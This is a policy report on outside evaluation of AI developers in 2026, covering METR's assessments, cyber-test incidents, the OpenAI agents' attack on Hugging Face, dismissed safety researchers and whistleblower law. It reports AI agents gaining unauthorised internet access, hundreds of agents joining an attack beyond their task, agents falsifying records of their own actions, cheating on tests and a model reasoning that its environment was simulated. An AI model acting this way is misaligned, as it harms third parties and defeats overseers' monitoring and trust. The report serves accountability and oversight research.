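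The study concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The conclusion does not mean that any such deployment had happened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. This is METR's opinion of its own work, though the access was unusual.

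METR wrote a private report for each company before preparing the public one. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made small corrections after they commented. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but a customer or legislator can't use the report to tell which of them has the weakest safeguards.

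METR also reviews companies' own safety arguments. METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research. METR published its original review, an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, and an explanation of how the two reviews differed. Readers can therefore see how outside criticism affected the company's text, which they can't do when a system card only mentions outside testing in a sentence.

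### The cyber tests of summer 2026

Outside access narrowed two months after METR's report. Anthropic later disclosed that it had begun reviewing records of its models' hacking tests on 23 July and had stopped all such tests that day after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. OpenAI had revealed a similar failure, the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 July. Anthropic eventually identified three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

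According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside firm's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access. The models were running without their usual filters because testers wanted to measure what they could do. The earliest incident took place in April, and a letter from US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that nobody had noticed it for about three months. The letter also quoted Anthropic's account of one case, in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

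Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" but paused its own only briefly, Reuters reported. It also paused some of its riskier model training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 31 August, it announced that outside testing had resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new rules for third-party testers, tighter containment and closer monitoring.

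Two of OpenAI's outside testing partners also found that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI describes these incidents as separate from the Hugging Face attack. It responded by revising its requirements for high-risk tests. According to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*, the revisions include how testers isolate a model, what passwords it can reach and when testers must stop.

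Anthropic had good reason to pause the tests, because its models had entered other organisations' computers and continuing before finding the cause could have harmed more people. The fault in the test environment also explains why outside tests stayed suspended for longer than internal ones. But for several weeks Anthropic could examine the hacking abilities of its unreleased models while the outside evaluators covered by the pause could not. Anthropic decided when the pause began, whom it covered and when it ended. A regulator might have ordered the same pause, but it could also have required the company to hold back any new model until outsiders had tested it.

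The incidents also suggest that deeper access would not be enough to catch every serious fault. Anthropic had far more access to its models than any outside tester, and it acknowledges that its own pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a model gets a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model breaks the rules.

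### The security case for limiting access

Outside testing creates security risks beyond models escaping from a test. A report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) on securing outsiders' access to frontier AI sets out both why access strengthens assessments and what threats it creates. Charnock and colleagues describe several of these threats. The probabilities that help a tester measure rare replies can also reveal a model's size and design. A tester who learns how to get past a safety filter has instructions that a criminal could use. A helpful-only model could help a dishonest tester carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

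Other industries have ways of reducing such risks. Auditors can work in a supervised room, use accounts that expire automatically and see only the files they need. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let testers examine it through a restricted connection. Charnock and colleagues think measures like these would probably make wider access safe enough. They wrote in January 2026, before the summer's incidents, and mostly discuss what evaluators might leak or misuse. A hacking test also needs reliable barriers around the model itself, which smaller evaluators may find expensive to build. It seems reasonable to require these barriers for hacking tests, but the need for them is a poor reason to deny a tester more time or a look at internal safety reports.

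### Wider access and heavier redaction

By November 2026, METR had seen more of Anthropic's internal data than before, but could publish less of what it saw. From 12 August to 29 October, it interviewed staff and examined information on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

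METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

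His second reason deserves some weight, because a description of what makes AI research faster could help others speed up theirs. But withholding that description also protects Anthropic from competitors, and the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. METR still criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. It had read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

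That is a significant criticism from an invited evaluator, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it. In the spring, METR could say that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. In November, METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Readers of the November report can't tell which missing passages would have helped a competitor and which would only have embarrassed Anthropic.

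## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved.

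Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack and published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The inquiry concerned harm that another company had already suffered, so OpenAI had more to lose from its findings than from those of a pre-release test.

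### From two days to six

OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on 29 July and planned a two-day visit starting that evening. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They asked for more and got about 200. Late on the last day, they received all the messages the agents had sent one another. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

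OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much fuller set for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believed covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

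The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of their own actions. Cotra said the team discovered the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprinted New York Times story. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public report would have missed both findings. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but it could have decided that two days were enough.

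Six days was still too little time for three people to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. OpenAI helped by raising the team's usage limit tenfold. But the analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The team also ran twelve automated searches for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

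### Who controlled the inquiry

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a reasonable question, and the investigators found that impossible tasks in the test had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. Its answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's training to the design of the test.

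The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another. Readers can therefore learn very little from the report about how well OpenAI managed the agents, though they can learn a great deal about the agents themselves.

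OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records dated from 7 July or later, so several critics describe the scope as a single week. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, which gave OpenAI a reason to end the period there. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

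The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside could test whether the model would do the same thing under slightly different conditions. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data and could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

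OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. Nearly everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could redact most of what they might want to publish. For example, it allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, although their confidential report to the company had included more than a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others.

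The report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This assurance is useful but narrower than it may seem. As with METR's spring report, redactions can leave a conclusion intact while removing some of the evidence that would have helped readers judge it.

OpenAI also commented on four drafts. Wijk and colleagues say they responded with corrections and with edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Corrections improve a report, but changes of emphasis are harder to assess, because most people will read only the opening pages of a 91-page document and the order of the findings affects what they remember. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

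### The effect of hoping for another invitation

The investigators disclosed in a footnote that they had worried that if their report made companies regret letting outsiders in, the next developer with a serious accident might keep them out. Reuters publicised the footnote in October, reporting that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. The investigators stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

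The investigators could have softened their report without anyone at OpenAI asking them to. Suppose they could truthfully write either that a company's monitoring "failed" or that it "did not raise an alert in time". The milder wording would seem more responsible if the harsher one might lead another company to hide its next accident. A long report involves hundreds of such decisions, including which example to put first, how to title a section and which redactions to dispute. Even if each decision is defensible, the report can be gentler than the one the same people would have written with a guaranteed right to return. Readers can't detect the difference because they see only the published version.

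Refusing the company's money doesn't remove this pressure, because METR still needs OpenAI's transcripts even if donors pay its staff. The pressure can also affect people who aren't acting out of self-interest. The investigators feared that companies would shut out evaluators in general, which would be bad for everyone, and a conscientious person may feel that fear more strongly than a cynical one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

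An evaluator also has a reason not to soften its findings. If it looks tame, it loses its reputation, and with it much of its value to a company that wants to be believed. The report was unflattering to OpenAI. It described hundreds of agents joining an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task, and found none that had tried to alert a human. As with METR's spring pilot, the admission is evidence of pressure but not of a false finding, and it can't be used to measure how much milder the report became.

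METR did receive more invitations. By October it was investigating Anthropic's own incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November OpenAI named it as one of four outside assessors, though Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. These invitations don't prove that restraint in August had helped, but they do show that the investigators were right to expect to deal with the same companies again.

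### Objections to the terms, and the case for accepting them

According to the New York Times story in The Indian Express, OpenAI had "dictated the terms" of the inquiry. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, criticized the inquiry for covering a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He said the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably revealed more about how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse. She argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

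Online commenters made similar complaints. Some also objected to using a model involved in the attack to analyse the evidence, because this could fail badly if models ever colluded in earnest. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut text and decide whether to invite anyone next time. Several of the same people thought the investigators had done well with what they were given, but criticised OpenAI for setting the terms and then taking credit for openness.

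Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) repeated the complaint about the terms in a letter to OpenAI and cited newer research suggesting that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported the inquiry, called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the public learned far more than it otherwise would have. OpenAI had already described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, but the outside report added that about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also found that the agents could already produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. News reports had often wrongly described the break-in as an attempt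 to steal the answers. OpenAI's own report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini noted, but the investigators at least described what the instructions had required.

Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish this level of detail. A company that wanted to hide the episode could have released a short statement and refused all visitors. If the investigators had held out for better terms, they might have got them, or the public might have got only OpenAI's version. Given that choice, their decision to accept was reasonable. The arrangement itself is harder to defend, because OpenAI limited the choice.

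The invited inquiry also gave OpenAI a report to cite instead of releasing evidence. Representative Casar had asked the company for logs of the incidents. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that OpenAI had not released them and had pointed instead to several published documents, including the METR and Redwood report. A letter from one member of Congress can't compel an answer. The investigators had read more than a thousand transcripts but couldn't pass them on, so someone in Casar's position could only read their account.

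### How air-accident investigators work

When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates, and the airline doesn't get to choose a different investigator. The NTSB determines the probable cause of the accident and recommends ways to prevent another. Federal law allows it to inspect the site, take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, order tests, and summon witnesses to testify under oath. The airline must preserve the evidence until investigators take it.

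The Board needs the industry's help, much as Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's researchers to explain the data. It lets airlines, manufacturers and unions help collect facts because they know the aircraft best. They may suggest conclusions, but the Board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. The law also protects trade secrets, but the Board may publish one if health or safety requires it, normally after hearing the company's objections. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided whether to publish its own trade secrets.

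One example of these powers in practice is the NTSB's investigation of the collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, held a 33-hour hearing over three days that summer and finished with a public meeting about a year after the accident. According to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), the NTSB's head said that inaction by government agencies had contributed to the crash. The final report made 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The agencies concerned could not stop the NTSB from investigating later crashes, however much they disliked its findings.

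The Board is only a partial model of binding oversight, since it can compel evidence and publish without consent but can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. After the Washington collision, members of Congress drafted a bill to require action from the departments responsible. The Board also depends on Congress for money. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* shows its staff falling from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 by September 2025, partly because of a hiring freeze. The Board took a year to finish its investigation, while the team at OpenAI published within four weeks of agreeing terms. That speed is a real advantage of the voluntary inquiry for technology that changes as fast as AI, although the Board's urgent recommendations in March show that an agency can make recommendations before it finishes.

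An AI investigator would also have less to work with at first than an air accident investigator. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, but OpenAI's transcripts did not record when each action took place. The company said it could not reconstruct the times within the limits of the inquiry, so the investigators had to estimate them. A legal power to seize records would be much more useful if developers also had a duty to keep good ones.

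### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

In late July, just before agreeing terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating misbehaviour by AI agents. Companies would log incidents and examine the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted to know what had driven the agents, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would address the cause.

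| METR's proposal | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| See complete transcripts or the test environments | Nearly complete transcripts for the main week, on the third visit |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
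| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |
| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August report did that well. But the report could not explain why the agents behaved as they did, and that explanation is what would most likely help prevent another attack. For still deeper work, METR suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining to see what changed. Such experiments require a lot of computing power and access to the company's most closely guarded information, so a developer has strong reasons to refuse them even when it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

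METR's plan would still depend on companies agreeing to it. In a proposal reported by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in outside experts such as METR. Its investigators would have less reason to soften a draft, since their access to the next incident would not depend on whether the company liked the last report. Congress would have to decide which incidents are serious enough to trigger an investigation. It would also need to let victims report them, because OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked anyone, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI found out.

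## The researchers OpenAI dismissed and the legal protection of employees

The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI's staff for its evidence, and its main technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. About five weeks after the team published its report, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so the dismissals matter for outside scrutiny of developers.

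### The leak investigation and the dismissals

Balesni and Korbak were lead authors on a 2025 paper, co-written with Wang and others, which argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research and soon one of the Hugging Face investigators, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what followed.

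Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal in an OpenAI messaging channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August, he and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, because of the investigation. They used OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

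On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

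The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other safety bodies. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by the Substack newsletter thezvi.

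OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in their letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

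### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

The two sides agree on more than their public statements might suggest. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. He and Balesni don't deny using disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang accepts that she opened an email addressed to an executive.

The three researchers disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries an NPR report. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone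 outside the company, and Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong. The spokeswoman also said Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

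No public document establishes what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule it believes they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little, since employers usually keep personnel matters private and describing a leaked secret in detail would leak it again, but a company with weak evidence would also have reason to say little.

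Balesni has raised a third possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI could have sincerely believed it had found a leak and been wrong.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so from January they will control the committees that can issue subpoenas for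 such information. Press coverage to early December does not appear to mention a lawsuit or formal complaint by any of the three.

### The effect on other employees

OpenAI says the three researchers broke a serious rule, but its remaining staff don't know which rule or how they broke it. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for contacts it had approved. Their colleagues can draw much the same practical lesson from either account, because people who talked to an outside evaluator as part of their work have lost their jobs, and nobody has explained which conversation was the mistake.

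Suppose an evaluator working inside OpenAI asks an engineer why the company's monitoring software failed to notice that a model had disabled its own logs. An honest answer might be that the model does much of its reasoning in a form the software can't read. That is important safety information, but it may also reveal a valuable trade secret. The engineer's manager may not know whether the engineer is allowed to share it either, and the evaluator's visit may end before the legal department replies, so it is safer for the engineer to give a vague answer.

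A written rule would help employees know what they can share. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff access to its systems, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. But Balesni and Greenblatt were worried about model architecture, because it can determine whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning. Evaluators may therefore not get an answer even when a clear rule protects the employee.

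Employees also need someone outside the company to decide whether they have broken the rule. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach, chose the penalty and described the case to the public. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety bodies, which had no evident duty to rule on it. A court could examine the phone records and the policy in private, hear both sides and decide the case without publishing the secret. Colleagues would then at least know whether OpenAI had applied its rule honestly.

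Evidence that employees are now more reluctant to speak comes mainly from the dismissed researchers. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening. Some former OpenAI staff agree. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, warned employees of AI companies that they could be dismissed at any time.

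These accounts are plausible, but the people giving them are in dispute with OpenAI or no longer work there. In the main coverage, no current employee has publicly described the fear under their own name. Employees might be silent because they are afraid, or because most of them accept the company's explanation or have been told not to comment. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups. It had also tolerated sharp criticism from Korbak, who had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. That supports OpenAI's claim that it permits dissent, but it could also make his dismissal more alarming to colleagues who had relied on the same freedom.

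The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, said two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. An outside investigator would have been unlikely to learn of them unless a current or former employee spoke up.

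### The secrecy terms of 2024 and the "right to warn"

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. Vox exposed the terms that May, and OpenAI dropped them within days. The reform depended on someone being willing to risk that much money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed course because of press coverage, while the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

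On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. About half remained anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

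The signatories asked AI companies for four promises:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, provided employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

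The second promise would have been the most useful to someone in Balesni's position, because it would have given employees an approved way to contact an outside expert body.

Another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost his job in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account in Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he had earlier sent board members a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient". He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had checked for sensitive material, and that OpenAI staff normally shared such documents for feedback. OpenAI disputed many of his later claims about its work. But because Aschenbrenner knew which document was at issue, he could defend himself publicly in a way that Korbak and Balesni can't.

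Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, describe another case from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An employer can almost always give another reason for a dismissal, so a law against retaliation is of little use if the employee has to prove the employer's motive.

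### What whistleblower law covers

California and the European Union now have laws that protect people who report dangers or lawbreaking at AI companies. A bill in Congress would do the same across the United States.

| Law | People it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
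| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |

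California's SB 53 addresses part of the 2024 complaint by letting employees report dangers that break no law. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation.

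SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to METR or Redwood Research, because private evaluators are not among the permitted recipients. California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in any job who report lawbreaking, would not protect such a disclosure either. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations.

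The three researchers might still have a claim under SB 53 over what they told their own managers. Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes the company dismissed him for it. To win, he would first have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, which may be difficult if he was worried about future designs. He would also have to show that his warnings probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove to a judge, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. It has not had to explain itself to a judge so far.

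In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. The EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who make such reports from retaliation since August 2026. If employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it had another justification for its actions. This protection would help an engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office much more than one in San Francisco, who could use the channel but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

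European law comes closest to protecting disclosures to an evaluator. It protects people who disclose a breach publicly if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. The Directive's preamble gives telling civil society organisations as an example of public disclosure, so a nonprofit such as METR might qualify. But this protection is a last resort for people reporting a breach of the law, and it was not designed for the routine professional contact that Korbak and Balesni describe. Reports to an outside organisation would also count if the company had appointed it to run its internal reporting channel, but that again depends on the company's choice.

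Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes first. The bill would extend protection beyond California and beyond safety staff, but would not cover a disclosure to a private evaluator either.

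Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect such disclosures, and there is a good argument for his view. Anyone can call themselves a safety researcher, and METR works with several of OpenAI's competitors. If employees could lawfully give trade secrets to any group they trusted, companies would have a strong reason to keep secrets from their own safety teams.

A narrower rule would avoid most of that problem. It could protect an employee who answers questions from an evaluator the company has already admitted, as long as the questions concern the subject the evaluator came to study and the evaluator has a legal duty of confidentiality. California could limit this protection to evaluators that earn its new state designation for independent verifiers. Such a rule would probably have covered much of Korbak's work with METR, though not Balesni's discussions with Greenblatt about future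 model designs. It would not protect someone who leaked to a reporter, and a court could decide whether an employee had done that or had answered an evaluator's questions.

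## Embedded evaluators: the promises of September 2026 and the contracts of November

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with an employee's level of access. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match him and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

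OpenAI gave a more detailed position within days. It agreed that assessors, its word for evaluators, should have "editorial independence", but said that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. This was already narrower than Altman's promise, because an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask before looking into something odd in a training log, which an employee can usually do without asking.

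### The evaluators' conditions and the White House Accord

Evaluators and academics responded on 18 September with terms of their own. More than 100 people initially signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, so they had a direct interest in the contracts they were describing. The letter sets five conditions:

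1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. No AI company may own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
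4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff candidly and one to one.

A company could meet most of these conditions by signing a suitable contract. The funding required by the fourth is harder to secure, because an evaluator can hardly count on money from a company it has just criticised.

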